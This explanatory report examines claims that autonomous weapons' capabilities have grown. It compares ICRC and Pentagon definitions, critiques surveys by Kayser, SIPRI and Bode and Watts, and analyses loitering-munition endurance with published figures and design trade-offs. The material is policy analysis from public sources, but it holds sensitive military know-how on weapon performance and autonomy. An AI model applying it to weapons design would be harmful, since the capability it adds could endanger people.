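# How the capabilities of autonomous weapons have grown: endurance, area, target types, numbers and tasks without human involvement

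## What an autonomous weapon is and what is said to have grown

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, uses sensor data to select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. The class includes older weapons such as the close-in guns that warships use to shoot down incoming missiles, the active protection systems that stop rockets just short of a tank and, on some definitions, mines. It also includes some loitering munitions, which are single-use flying weapons that can wait over an area for a target and destroy themselves in the attack. A weapon can meet the definition without artificial intelligence, using only a simple sensor and a fixed rule.

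*Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (Kayser, 2021), a research report which the Stop Killer Robots campaign published in December 2021, listed several ways in which the capabilities of autonomous weapons had grown. The scope of that claim depends on what counts as an autonomous weapon, and people define the term differently.

### Two definitions

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, defines an autonomous weapon in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention after activation. Its sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, movement, shape, weight or a radio signal, and the weapon strikes when the readings fit a target profile, the set of sensor readings that it treats as a target. A profile describes a kind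 of thing, for instance the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle, and does not identify an individual vehicle. Davison concludes in *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, an explainer for the ICRC, that the person who activates the weapon therefore does not know specifically who or what it will strike, nor precisely where or when.

The other widely used definition comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that governs how the department develops and fields these weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...", where "engage" means attack. The 2012 version had "human operator", as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted, but dropping "human" changes little because the 2023 directive's glossary defines an operator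 as a person.

The American definition quoted above dates from January 2023, and its wording may change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year afterwards. US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary about the risks of a rapid revision, including that it might curtail the ability of commanders and operators to exercise human judgement.

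Both definitions exclude some similar systems. A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon, however far it flies, if a person finds the target on a screen and fires. Nor is an uncrewed vehicle that only steers itself. The Seagull, a 12-metre Israeli boat that can stay at sea for more than four days, navigates autonomously, but according to Kayser people control its machine gun remotely. A guided missile may use terminal guidance, software that steers it over the final stretch to a target, but it is also excluded if an officer chose the target, such as a ship, before firing.

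Single-use drones cause more confusion, partly because news reports tend to call them all "kamikaze drones". A loitering munition can wait over an area, while a one-way attack drone flies to a target without a long wait, usually along a planned route. Neither name indicates whether the weapon is autonomous. A one-way attack drone bound for fixed coordinates does not select a target, because someone chose the coordinates before launch. A loitering munition may select one, because it can arrive before anyone knows where the target will be. But many of the loitering munitions on the market in 2021 reportedly required an operator to approve the strike, as Kayser acknowledged.

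### Where the definitions part

The definitions differ most plainly on mines. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons because a sensor sets them off and nobody picks the victim. The American directive explicitly excludes them. Operating unattended for years looks like a recent development only if mines are left out, because mines have long been able to do it.

Homing weapons are harder to classify. The U.S. Department of Defense calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is intended to attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A specific target group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. The category includes missiles that find their target only after launch, provided that the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that only the selected target is in view when the seeker switches on. The ICRC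 likewise excludes weapons whose autonomy is limited to navigation or "locking on" to pre-defined targets, but its definition depends on whether a sensor reading and a general target profile trigger the strike, not on tactics or intentions. So a missile that an officer fires towards one ship, and that then homes on the first ship-like object it detects, is semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition and arguably autonomous under the ICRC's.

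The American definition is also unclear on its own terms. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a Just Security commentary on the pending update, describes a brigade that launches a group of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, the delay and the search are enough to leave it unclear under the directive whether a person still selected the targets.

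No treaty gives a common definition of autonomous weapons either. States have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In November 2026 they gave their experts another two years without deciding whether any eventual rules will be binding, the Turkish outlet Anews reported.

### One attack, step by step

The steps in an attack are finding, identifying, tracking, choosing and attacking a target, then assessing the result. Soldiers call this a "detect-to-engage" sequence or a "kill chain", according to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank.

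Israel Aerospace Industries describes two ways of operating the Mini Harpy, a loitering munition it introduced in 2019. The weapon detects radar emissions and carries a camera. In the usual description, an operator watches the video, approves the strike and can stop it up to the last moment. The company also advertises a "fully autonomous" option. Kayser found it unclear what that would entail, but thought the weapon most likely detects and attacks without human approval. The table shows who or what acts at each step when a commander wants to destroy an air-defence radar whose crew keeps it switched off most of the time. It follows Kayser's reading of the autonomous option.

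| Step | With an operator's approval | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | People set the area, the waiting time and the kind of signal that counts as a target | People set the same things |
| Finding | The munition's sensor picks up a radar signal | The same |
| Identifying | Software compares the signal with the target profile; the operator checks the video | Software compares the signal with the target profile |
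| Tracking | The munition keeps its sensors on the source | The same |
| Choosing | The operator approves this radar or refuses it | A match with the profile is enough |
| Attacking | The munition dives; the operator can still call it off | The munition dives |
| Assessing | People, from the last video and from other sources | People, from other sources |

The machine performs most of the steps in both columns. The columns differ in the identification check and the choice of target, and therefore in when a person last exercises judgement. In the right-hand column, people choose before launch, and they choose a kind of signal within an area over a period of time. The weapon then "selects" a target only in the loose sense that a measurement meets a stored condition. The ICRC objects to calling this a decision by the weapon, on the ground that a human always decides to launch it and to carry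 out the attack. People do the assessment in both cases because the munition has destroyed itself.

An attack in the right-hand column is not necessarily autonomous under the American definition. If reconnaissance has found a particular radar, and the crew launches the munition so that no other radar is likely to come within range of its sensor, the Pentagon could class the weapon as semi-autonomous even though nobody watches the video. The same munition, with no change to its hardware, is autonomous if the crew sends it against any radar of that type in the district.

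### Approval, supervision and neither

Under human approval, usually called having a human "in the loop", a person must authorise each attack. Under human supervision, with a human "on the loop", the weapon attacks unless a person stops it. If the operator does nothing, perhaps because the radio link has failed or there are too many screens to watch, a weapon that needs approval will not attack, but a supervised one will, unless its designers have built in a rule that aborts the attack. In the third arrangement there is neither approval nor supervision, and nobody can intervene once the weapon is active.

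Supervised weapons count as autonomous under both definitions. The ICRC says that human operators who can intervene supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time today, and that militaries use most of these weapons only where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. The value of supervision depends on how much time the operator has to intervene. Israel Aerospace Industries advertises that the Mini Harpy destroys a threat within seconds of its appearance, so a supervisor would have only those seconds to notice a mistake.

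The United States is considering a move, roughly, from human approval to human supervision. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story from June 2026, described unpublished targeting doctrine from that April. Under the current practice described in the doctrine, a human initiates actions. In the future systems it describes, AI initiates them "with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

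A weapon can be autonomous in some functions and not in others. For example, it can fly and recognise targets by itself but still need a person's approval to attack. Just Security reported that the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril can recognise and track targets autonomously and coordinate with one another, and that the company has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop". But in a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said that the operator makes the final decision on whether to engage. The drones therefore reportedly operate as semi-autonomous weapons, although they could plausibly operate as autonomous ones. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, another American loitering munition, could pursue a selected target after losing their data link, but operators still piloted them for most of the flight.

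A specification sheet therefore cannot show whether a weapon is autonomous in use. Two armies may use the same model differently, and an army may change how it uses a weapon without visibly changing the weapon itself. Makers are not neutral sources either. Kayser warned that some companies use "autonomy" as a selling point, while others prefer to stress that humans decide.

Commanders want more autonomy mainly for speed, and according to doctrine seen by Bloomberg, the pace of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. Critics worry that the person who activates such a weapon can no longer foresee what it will hit, and so cannot judge beforehand whether each strike will be lawful.

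### The claim of December 2021

Kayser wrote the report for the campaign's research arm, together with the Dutch peace organisation PAX. Its central claim is that four things have increased over "recent years". The claim covers weapon systems "with autonomous functions", a wider group than autonomous weapons.

The first item is "the potential duration and geographical area of operation", two quantities that can vary independently. Duration, or endurance, is how long a weapon can keep operating after launch or placement. A mine has great endurance but covers almost no ground. Area may mean range, which is how far a weapon can travel from its launch point, or search area, which is the ground or water within which it may look for and attack a target. A one-way attack drone sent to fixed coordinates can have a very long range and no search area. Search area is what bears on autonomy, but Kayser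 does not specify which of the two grew. The word "potential" means that the item concerns what the weapons could do, whether or not anyone has used them that way.

The next capability said to have grown is "the types of targets that systems can be programmed to identify and engage". Its measure is the range of target profiles, from a radar's fairly distinctive signal to the shape of a tank or a person. Kayser attributed the change to better sensors and to advances in automatic target recognition, the software that matches sensor data to stored or learned target types.

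Kayser next lists "the number of systems that can operate together". A swarm is a group of uncrewed systems that exchange information and adjust to one another, so launching a hundred drones at once does not by itself create a swarm. According to the report itself, most swarms in 2021 were remote-controlled or preprogrammed.

The last item on the list is "the types of task that can be performed without human involvement", that is, navigation and the various targeting steps. This measure matters more than the others because endurance, area, target types and numbers describe how much a weapon can do once it is active, and all of them can rise while a person still approves every strike. That would be growth in the capability of drones in general. The claim holds for autonomous weapons as such only if the first four measures have grown in weapons that choose their own targets. Kayser conceded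 that the ten systems in the report were "not necessarily" autonomous weapons and that most kept a human decision at the point of attack, though many could be configured to work without one. The ICRC gave a similar list of trends in 2026, including swarming and a broadening of target types, but it cites Kayser's report among its sources, so the two lists are not independent.

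## The surveys behind the claim and what they can show

Kayser's claim that the capabilities of these weapons have increased could mean that the best weapon has improved, the typical weapon has improved, or armies use more of them. One of these measures can rise while another falls.

Suppose an army had five models of loitering munition in 2010, which could stay in the air for 9, 6, 5, 4 and 3 hours. By 2020 it had upgraded the longest-lasting model to 12 hours and replaced the other four with small ones that a soldier can carry, each of which lasts half an hour. The best endurance rose by a third, while the median (the middle value) fell from five hours to half an hour. If the army fired 10 munitions in 2010 and 500 of the small ones in 2020, use grew fiftyfold, even though the army didn't fire the 12-hour model that year. A ceasefire in 2021 would then reduce use to zero, but the weapons'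 capabilities would stay the same.

This invented case is close to the real history. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) describes a shift since the early 2010s from large munitions that attack radars towards small ones for infantry and special forces. The Israeli Harpy, an anti-radar munition whose development began in the 1980s, can fly for nine hours according to its maker, while the much newer Turkish Kargu-2 can fly for 30 minutes.

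The evidence also varies in quality and can be sorted into three grades. A capability is claimed if a maker or government has stated it, demonstrated if it has appeared in a documented test, and used if there is firm evidence of it from combat. Kayser reports, for example, that Russia "supposedly" tested five Marker ground robots that distributed targets among themselves without human involvement. That capability remains claimed until someone outside the programme can check what happened in the trial. Each grade applies to a particular function, not to the weapon as a whole. Russia has fired many Lancet loitering munitions in Ukraine, but this does not establish that any Lancet chose its own target.

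### The two large datasets

*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) is the largest of the surveys. It was carried out for SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies armaments and conflict. By April 2017 its dataset held 381 military systems from twelve of the world's largest arms-producing countries. A system qualified if it had an autonomous function in at least one of five areas: mobility, targeting, intelligence, cooperation with other systems, and monitoring its own condition. The dataset is therefore much broader than a list of autonomous weapons. It contains 195 unarmed systems, 175 armed ones and 11 whose status is unclear. Developers had finished work on 225 of the systems.

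Boulanin and Verbruggen found autonomy most often in mobility (277 systems). It supported targeting in 154 systems, which they grouped by what the software does.

| Role of autonomy in targeting | Systems |
|---|---|
| Helps a person, who decides whether to attack | 50 |
| Helps a person, but may or may not also be able to attack alone | 31 |
| Can attack without a person's direct involvement | 49 |
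| Finds targets for others, on a system that is unarmed (23) or of unknown status (1) | 24 |

Most of the 49 systems protect ships, bases or vehicles against incoming projectiles. Crews generally supervise them and use the autonomous mode only when a person would be too slow to respond. Loitering munitions were the only offensive weapons Boulanin and Verbruggen knew of that could find and attack targets on their own.

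Those 49 systems make up 13 per cent of the dataset, 28 per cent of its armed systems and 32 per cent of its systems with autonomy in targeting. None of these percentages is an estimate of how common autonomous weapons are in the world's arsenals, because Boulanin and Verbruggen did not draw a random sample and say that the dataset is not meant to be comprehensive. The dataset also counts models rather than individual weapons, so a gun mounted on a hundred warships counts once, as does a single prototype.

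The figure of 49 is less certain than it looks. In a footnote to it, Boulanin and Verbruggen write that they could not determine from open sources whether the recognition software was connected to automated fire control, which a system needs to attack without an operator's approval. That wording would better suit the 31 unclear systems, which they discuss just before, so the footnote may be misplaced. If they did mean it for the 49, the figure counts systems that might be able to attack without an operator's approval.

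Boulanin and Verbruggen's dataset excludes guided munitions such as cruise missiles and torpedoes, mainly because mapping them "would have been a study in itself". They discuss these weapons separately, using a sample they label non-representative. Excluding them can make autonomy in targeting look newer than it is, because some guided munitions search for a target after launch, and weapons of that type have existed for decades.

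Above all, the SIPRI dataset cannot show a trend on its own, because it covers a single month. One possible starting point for comparison is an older dataset by the researcher Heather Roff. According to the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, Roff listed 284 deployed systems from major manufacturers in Russia, China, the United States, France and Germany. She coded each one yes or no on about 20 variables, including navigation, homing, target identification and firing. Roff presented her findings in *Foreign Policy* in September 2016 under the headline "Weapons Autonomy Is Rocketing". Bode and Watts note that her dataset has since apparently gone offline.

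The difference between Roff's 284 systems and SIPRI's 381 a year later reflects what each survey counted, rather than growth of a third. Roff counted only deployed systems from five exporters, which left out Israel, the leading maker of loitering munitions. SIPRI's Boulanin and Verbruggen included Israel, six other countries that Roff did not cover, and systems still in development. Yes-or-no coding also can't show how much a capability has grown, because a weapon that can search for two hours and one that can search for nine both get a "yes".

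### Ten examples and 24 loitering munitions

Kayser chose ten systems to show how varied the field had become in capabilities, operating environments and countries of origin. He did not attempt a count. Four are loitering munitions, two are uncrewed boats, two are ground vehicles or families of them, and one is an armed helicopter drone. The tenth, Agile Condor, is a computer pod for the American Reaper drone rather than a weapon. Its software picks out possible targets from the aircraft's sensor data.

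Ten examples can show that a capability exists, but not how fast it has changed. These ten are poorly suited to showing any change, because Kayser dates them all between 2016 and 2021 and includes no older system for comparison. The choice of examples also adds bias, since a researcher who looks for systems with interesting autonomous features will, in any period, end up with a list that looks advanced for its time.

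The report contains one real time series, the US Army's robotics budget, which rose from $20 million in 2014 to $171 million in 2018 and $379 million in 2021, according to Kayser. This nineteenfold increase in seven years is good evidence that the army was putting more effort into robotics. The budget figures don't measure what the resulting machines could do or how many of them carried weapons.

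Watts and Bode's *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (2023) covers a single class of weapon in more depth. It describes 24 loitering munitions from ten countries, including eight from Israel and four from the United States. The analysis was published a month later in the report by Bode and Watts. They chose munitions from established producers, from countries that entered the market after about 2010, and from recent wars. This favours well-known weapons, though the catalogue includes a few that never entered service, such as Britain's cancelled Fire Shadow. It leaves out Iranian models, including the Shahed-136 that Russia has launched at Ukraine in large numbers, because information about the Shahed's autonomy was poor and it may not be a loitering munition. The catalogue is therefore little help in estimating how much armies use single-use drones in general.

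All 24 munitions appear to have some automated navigation. Makers or commentators credit at least eight with software that recognises targets or objects. Most are said to require a person to approve each strike, and a majority reportedly let the operator call off an attack.

These findings, arranged by date, do not straightforwardly support the December 2021 claim. The Harpy, which some analysts call the first loitering munition, is also among the most autonomous in the catalogue. Its maker advertises it as "fully autonomous", and it can attack a matching radar signal without an operator's approval. Most later designs keep a person involved in the decision to attack. Exceptions include Taiwan's Chien Hsiang, a 2017 munition that resembles the Harpy and could possibly operate without human approval. But if autonomy means attacking without approval, then by makers' accounts the typical loitering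 munition on the market has become less autonomous since the 1980s.

Bode and Watts nevertheless see a trend towards more autonomy, because many of the newer weapons appear to have a latent ability to find, select and strike targets without further human intervention. This is a reasonable concern, but it is about what the weapons could do, and Bode and Watts acknowledge that they can verify little. They have neither used these weapons nor watched anyone test them, and they call their entries "indicative". They also cannot tell whether armies have used the latent functions, since that depends on rules of engagement which armies do not publish.

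With so few entries, the classification of a single weapon also affects the results. The catalogue includes the Polish Warmate among 13 anti-personnel munitions, but a table in the accompanying report lists it as anti-armour. Moving one weapon changes a category's share by four percentage points, which could be mistaken for a trend when comparing two years.

The most recent of these works, *Increasing complexity* (Kayser and Pletsch, 2023), is an essay on trends and their legal implications that PAX published in October 2023. For an overview of weapons, it refers readers to earlier PAX reports, including the one from 2021. It argues that capabilities have grown by contrasting newer autonomous weapons with older ones, such as the Goalkeeper and Phalanx guns that shoot down incoming missiles. The older weapons stay in a fixed position near their operators and fire at simple kinds of target,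 while the newer ones move around, recognise more complex targets and may cooperate. This is a fair description of the weapons that have been added to arsenals, but it is a flawed measure of growth because it compares different kinds of weapon, and the Harpy was already a mobile autonomous weapon decades ago.

These works are also not fully independent of one another. Kayser wrote one, co-wrote another and commented on drafts of the Bode and Watts report. All four of his loitering munitions reappear in the catalogue, with the Mini Harpy listed as a variant of the Harpy. Later writers can also present one year's findings as a trend. In slides from 2024, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues describe the number of manufacturers of autonomous weapons as "large (and growing)" beside a map from Bode and Watts. The number may well be growing, but the map cannot show this because it covers only one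 year's findings.

### What the makers say

Almost all the information in these surveys comes from public sources, and much of it from companies that sell the systems. Boulanin and Verbruggen drew on industry guides, press releases, company websites, newspapers, interviews and YouTube videos. They looked for at least three independent sources for each system but often could not find them, so they colour-coded each entry by reliability. Bode and Watts preferred documents from manufacturers and defence ministries to media reports wherever they could, because journalists may repeat errors or deliberate disinformation. This protects against rumour but makes their survey rely more on the sellers.

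Sellers have reasons to exaggerate. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist whom Bode and Watts quote, observed that companies promote the autonomy of their loitering munitions when it often amounts to flight corrections on the way to a target that a person has identified. The companies' brochures support his observation. The Israeli company Elbit calls its SkyStriker "fully autonomous" but says in the same sentence that it strikes "operator-designated targets". The maker of the Warmate advertises a fully autonomous attack mode "on selected target[s]". Both descriptions are consistent with terminal guidance to a target that someone has already chosen.

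Sometimes a source's wording can be read in two ways. Kayser cites a report in *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, that Blowfish helicopter drones will engage a target autonomously once they receive an order to attack. The drones need human approval if the order names the target, but they may not if it only starts the mission. Kayser chose the first reading, but another researcher could have coded the drone the other way.

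Makers also play autonomy down, sometimes soon after promoting it, as STM did with its Kargu-2. In a 2018 video, STM called the weapon an "autonomous rotary wing attack drone", and it advertised both autonomous and manual modes. In 2021 a United Nations panel suggested that Kargu-2s had attacked fighters in Libya without needing a data link to an operator. STM later dropped the word "autonomous" from the product's description and said that autonomy is limited to navigation and that the operator carries out the strike. Bode and Watts think STM most likely changed only how it describes the weapon.

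Exaggeration that varies from year to year distorts a trend more than constant exaggeration, which would largely cancel out when years are compared. Companies' incentive to overstate autonomy changes with the market and with public attention. A survey that relied on STM's brochures would have recorded a fall in autonomy after 2021, even though the weapon had probably stayed the same.

Researchers who study the same weapons at about the same time reach different answers. Bode and Watts could find references to artificial intelligence for only two of the 24 munitions in their catalogue, the Lancet-3 and the Kargu-2. A few months later, Kayser and Pletsch wrote that drones and loitering munitions with AI were in widespread use in Ukraine. Alongside the Lancet, they named the Russian KUB and the American Switchblade, which are both in Bode and Watts's catalogue too. But they warn that arms producers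 often use AI terms for marketing and that outsiders can hardly verify how sophisticated the software is.

Captured weapons provide a partial check. In early 2023 Ukrainian forces recovered a Lancet that contained a processor well suited to image recognition. An AI scientist whom Kayser and Pletsch consulted called such a processor a necessary component of an autonomous weapon, but added that it would work equally well for navigation. Finding this kind of hardware can contradict a maker who denies having it, but cannot show what the software used it for.

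### Why the researchers still see a direction

Despite these caveats, the people who compiled the surveys remain confident that capabilities are growing, more because they know what drives the change than because of the counts. Kayser points to smaller and lighter parts, longer battery life, better sensors and faster processing, all of which remove limits on what a small weapon can do. Falling costs let companies experiment and make it affordable to destroy the weapon with its target. The United States, Western Europe, South Korea and Israel once dominated the field, but producers in China, Russia, Turkey and Eastern Europe have joined them. Kayser expects weapons to move further towards autonomy in small steps, with no single turning point.

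In the war in Ukraine, jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Kayser and Pletsch cite, regards this as the main reason both sides have shifted towards more AI in their weapons.

These are good reasons to expect better drones, but they don't show that armies will stop asking a person to approve each strike. The argument that armies will do so rests on how little prevents it. Kayser and Pletsch write that human approval "can be easily removed" from most loitering munitions. If they are right, each improvement in recognition or endurance also improves what these weapons could do without approval, even while a person still approves every strike. A sceptic could still object that removing approval is harder than "easily" suggests, because software that helps an attentive operator may be far too unreliable to work without one.

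The surveys allow one rough comparison, between 2017 and 2023. In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen reported that machine learning in weapons was confined to experimental research, and thought it unlikely to appear in deployed systems soon. In 2023 Bode and Watts found it, or at least claims of it, in two fielded loitering munitions, though only "to a very limited extent". This is the direction of change Kayser described, but the change is small and most of the evidence is of the claimed grade. Boulanin and Verbruggen reported even less change before 2017, writing that target recognition software had relied on the same principle since its invention in the 1970s.

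The surveys make it plausible that the most capable weapons have improved and that more countries make them. They provide little evidence about the typical weapon, and almost none about how often armies let a weapon attack without human approval. None of the counts goes past 2023, so evidence for later years has to come from individual weapons.

### What a proper time series would need

The definition of an autonomous weapon would have to stay the same from year to year, but the official one may change. The American directive now has a yearly review to keep pace with AI, and CSIS argues that its definition should change to treat the whole kill chain as a weapon system. If the Pentagon agreed and researchers followed the official wording, the number of autonomous weapons could rise sharply without any new weapon in the field. Researchers can avoid this by choosing one definition at the start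 and applying it to every year.

The easiest useful step would be to repeat the SIPRI count with the same twelve countries and the same rules. Ideally, the new count would also include guided munitions for both dates and the systems that armies have retired since the first count. Anyone who sorts only today's arsenal by age will find few old systems, because the retired ones are missing, and may mistake this for growth.

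Each entry should describe one version of a weapon, since a software update can change what the weapon does without changing its name. The entry should list endurance, search area and the other capabilities separately, in numbers where possible. For each function, it should also record when someone first claimed it, first demonstrated it and first used it in combat. The researcher would also need production and launch figures, or at least estimates of them, to say anything about typical weapons or about use.

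Two people should code every entry separately and publish their disagreements, which would have caught the misplaced Warmate. They should also keep copies of every brochure and the dataset, given what happened to STM's advertising and Roff's data.

The settings would be the hardest information to obtain, because only a crew's own armed forces are likely to know whether it switched on an autonomous mode on a given day. Bode and Watts urge states to release more about how people control these weapons in specific targeting decisions, and about operators' training. Without such disclosures, even a well-kept series would mostly track what the weapons can do.

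## How long the weapons can operate

The first capability on Kayser's list is duration. Manufacturers usually publish it as endurance, but a weapon may spend much of that time on tasks unrelated to choosing targets.

A weapon operates autonomously only while it may attack on its own, which can be a shorter period than its flight time, its waiting time or its time out of contact. For example, a loitering munition that can fly for nine hours and needs one hour to reach its search area can wait there for at most eight hours. If hills cut its radio link halfway through the flight out, it is out of contact with its operator for eight and a half hours. But if the commander has set it to attack matching targets only in the two hours before dawn, it operates as an autonomous weapon for only those two hours.

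A drone can fly for hours without ever operating as an autonomous weapon. *Armed uninhabited aerial vehicles and the challenges of autonomy* (Barrie, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) lists the drones that Azerbaijan fielded in its 2020 war with Armenia. They include the Bayraktar TB2, a reusable Turkish drone that carries missiles and can fly for 27 hours, and the Kargu, a loitering munition that lasts 15 minutes. If a crew picks the TB2's targets and fires its missiles throughout a flight, none of that flight counts as autonomous operation. A Kargu set to choose its own targets would operate autonomously for longer.

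Time out of contact is also a poor measure of how long a weapon can select and attack targets on its own. A one-way attack drone flying to fixed coordinates may have no link to anyone for hours, yet it never selects a target. A supervised weapon can attack on its own while in perfect contact with its operator. The Harpy is unusual because these times are nearly the same. Its maker sells it as a "fire and forget" weapon, so it can operate without contact from launch and may attack at any time while it waits for a target. Watts and Bode report that the maker later developed a data link that lets an operator designate targets.

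Armies rarely disclose how long they allow a weapon to attack on its own, but the weapon's endurance sets an upper limit.

### What limits endurance

Endurance is usable stored energy divided by average power. A drone with 100 usable watt-hours in its battery that draws 200 watts on average can fly for half an hour. To make it fly longer, a designer has to store more energy or reduce the power it draws, but extra weight increases the power it needs.

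The power an aircraft needs to stay in the air rises faster than its weight. In *Performance analysis and design of loitering munitions*, Voskuijl (2022) derives that a propeller aircraft's endurance is inversely proportional to its weight raised to the power of 1.5, if the wing and the battery's energy stay the same. A munition that is 10 per cent heavier therefore flies for about 13 per cent less time. This means a heavier warhead reduces endurance even if it displaces no fuel or battery. Some munitions come with a choice of warhead, and the lighter one allows a longer flight.

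A payload greatly shortens the flight of the Drone 40, a small Australian quadcopter that soldiers fire from a grenade launcher. Kayser reports a maximum flight time of 30 to 60 minutes, but only about 12 minutes with a payload of 110 grams. The drone weighs 180 grams, apparently without its payload, so the payload makes it about 60 per cent heavier. The power an ideal rotor needs to hover rises with weight raised to the exponent 1.5. By that rule, the payload roughly doubles the power needed and halves the flight time from 30 minutes to about 15, which is close to the reported 12. The 60-minute figure fits this estimate less well and presumably refers to easier conditions or a different configuration.

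Someone comparing weapons could therefore cite a source for a Drone 40 endurance of either 12 minutes or an hour. A difference in payload may also explain why Barrie and colleagues give the Israeli SkyStriker two hours while Gettinger (2023), in *Database of One-Way Attack Drones*, gives it one. Gettinger's figure is for a 10-kilogram payload, and Barrie and colleagues do not state the payload weight for theirs.

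Weapons that burn fuel can operate longer than battery-powered ones because fuel stores far more energy for its weight. A kilogram of petrol contains roughly 12 kilowatt-hours, and a kilogram of lithium-ion battery about 0.25. A small petrol engine may waste four fifths of its energy and an electric motor only a tenth, but petrol still delivers about ten times as much useful work per kilogram. An aircraft also gets lighter as it burns fuel, while a battery weighs the same as it drains.

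In Voskuijl's collection of 52 loitering munitions from 16 countries, heavier designs generally fly for longer. Every design below 6 kilograms runs on batteries and every design above 40 kilograms has a piston engine. The smallest carry a grenade-sized warhead and fly for 10 minutes, while the largest carry warheads of up to 30 kilograms and fly for around 10 hours. Voskuijl also fitted a curve to the 17 designs of conventional aeroplane shape for which he had figures. It implies about 15 minutes of flight for a munition weighing 1 kilogram, 70 minutes for 10 kilograms and a little over five hours for 100 kilograms. The curve is only a rough guide, because weight accounts for about half of the variation in flight time.

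Long, slender wings give the best endurance but are hard to fold into a launch canister, so a munition that fits in a soldier's backpack loses flight time because of its wing shape as well as its size. Rotors need more energy than fixed wings, but they let the munition hover, which is useful among buildings. Electric motors are quieter than petrol engines. A designer may accept a flight time of half an hour to get a munition that is portable, quiet or able to hover.

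Kayser credited part of the growth in duration to longer battery life. This can apply only to the smaller weapons, because the long-lasting ones burn petrol. Even for the smaller weapons the effect is modest, since doubling the energy a battery stores at the same weight would increase operating time from half an hour to an hour. Voskuijl expects the boundary between battery-powered and engine-powered weapons to shift gradually as batteries improve.

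Endurance is also one of the main technical limits on uncrewed systems in general, according to Grand-Clément's *Uncrewed Aerial, Ground, and Maritime Systems*, a report for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. Remedies under development include hydrogen fuel cells and solid-state batteries, which would store more energy than today's batteries but cost more. Researchers are also working on solar cells that could collect infrared light at night.

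### The published figures

The table below gives the endurance and range of weapons from the 1980s to 2021. For the aerial weapons, the dates are the years their makers unveiled them, according to Gettinger, and most of the figures come from Watts and Bode's catalogue. Kayser is the source for the vessels, the Mini Harpy and the Drone 40. The evidence column grades how well the endurance and range figures are supported, rather than whether the weapon has been used, because a strike after 10 minutes in the air does not show that the weapon could have stayed up for 40.

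| System | Unveiled | Endurance | Range | Evidence | Can it attack without approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy (Israel) | 1986 | 9 hours | 200 km | Claimed | Yes, by its maker's account |
| Fire Shadow (UK, cancelled) | 2008 | 6 hours | 150 km | Claimed | No, by its maker's account |
| Harop (Israel) | 2009 | 9 hours | 200 km | Claimed | Maker describes operator control; some analysts say it can |
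| Hero-120 (Israel) | 2015 | 1 hour | 40 km | Claimed | No, by its maker's account |
| Drone 40 (Australia) | 2016 | 30–60 minutes; about 12 with 110 g | 20 km | Claimed | No, by its maker's account |
| Seagull, a boat (Israel) | 2016 | Over 4 days | Not given | Claimed | No, people control its gun remotely |
| Chien Hsiang (Taiwan) | 2017 | 5 hours | 1,000 km | Claimed | Possibly |
| Kargu-2 (Turkey) | 2017 | 15–30 minutes | 10 km | Claimed | Disputed; its maker denies it |
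| Mini Harpy (Israel) | 2019 | 2 hours | 100 km | Claimed | Yes, as an option its maker advertises |
| JARI, a boat (China) | 2019 | Not given | 926 km | Claimed | Unclear |
| Samad-3 (Houthi forces, Yemen) | 2019 | 8 hours | Over 1,200 km | Endurance claimed; range used | Apparently not; it flies to a preset target |
| Lancet-3 (Russia) | 2021 | 40 minutes | 40 km | Claimed | Not established |

The sources give different ranges and development dates for some of these weapons. Gettinger gives the Harpy a range of 150 kilometres rather than 200, and the Chien Hsiang 1,100 rather than 1,000. Voskuijl dates the Harpy's development to the 1990s, but Watts and Bode say it began in the 1980s. These differences are too small to affect the comparison between weapons that can operate for hours and those that can operate for minutes.

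Range figures can mislead by much more. Gettinger gives the Samad-3, a one-way attack drone, a range of 200 kilometres. In August 2019 Houthi forces claimed an attack by 10 drones on an oil refinery at Shaybah in Saudi Arabia, and a United Nations panel confirmed that they had used the Samad-3. Voskuijl simulated the flight with that day's weather, assuming a launch near Sa'dah in Yemen, 1,234 kilometres from the refinery. The simulated drone arrived with about a fifth of its fuel left, and it still reached the target when he varied the uncertain inputs. Gettinger's figure may therefore describe something other than how far the drone can fly, such as the reach of a radio link.

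This attack is also the best evidence in the table for endurance in combat. At the top speed Gettinger lists, 250 kilometres an hour, the flight would have taken about five hours. But if the drones flew to coordinates that someone had chosen, they did not attack autonomously at any point in the flight.

A weapon may also be unable to wait once it has flown its full range. A Chien Hsiang cruising at 200 kilometres an hour would use up its five hours of endurance flying 1,000 kilometres, leaving no time to search. Taiwanese officials say that if it loses a radar's signal, it can circle for more than 500 kilometres in case the radar comes back on. At the same speed, 500 kilometres would take two and a half hours, half its endurance. The Harpy would have most of its nine hours left after flying its full range of 200 kilometres at almost any plausible speed.

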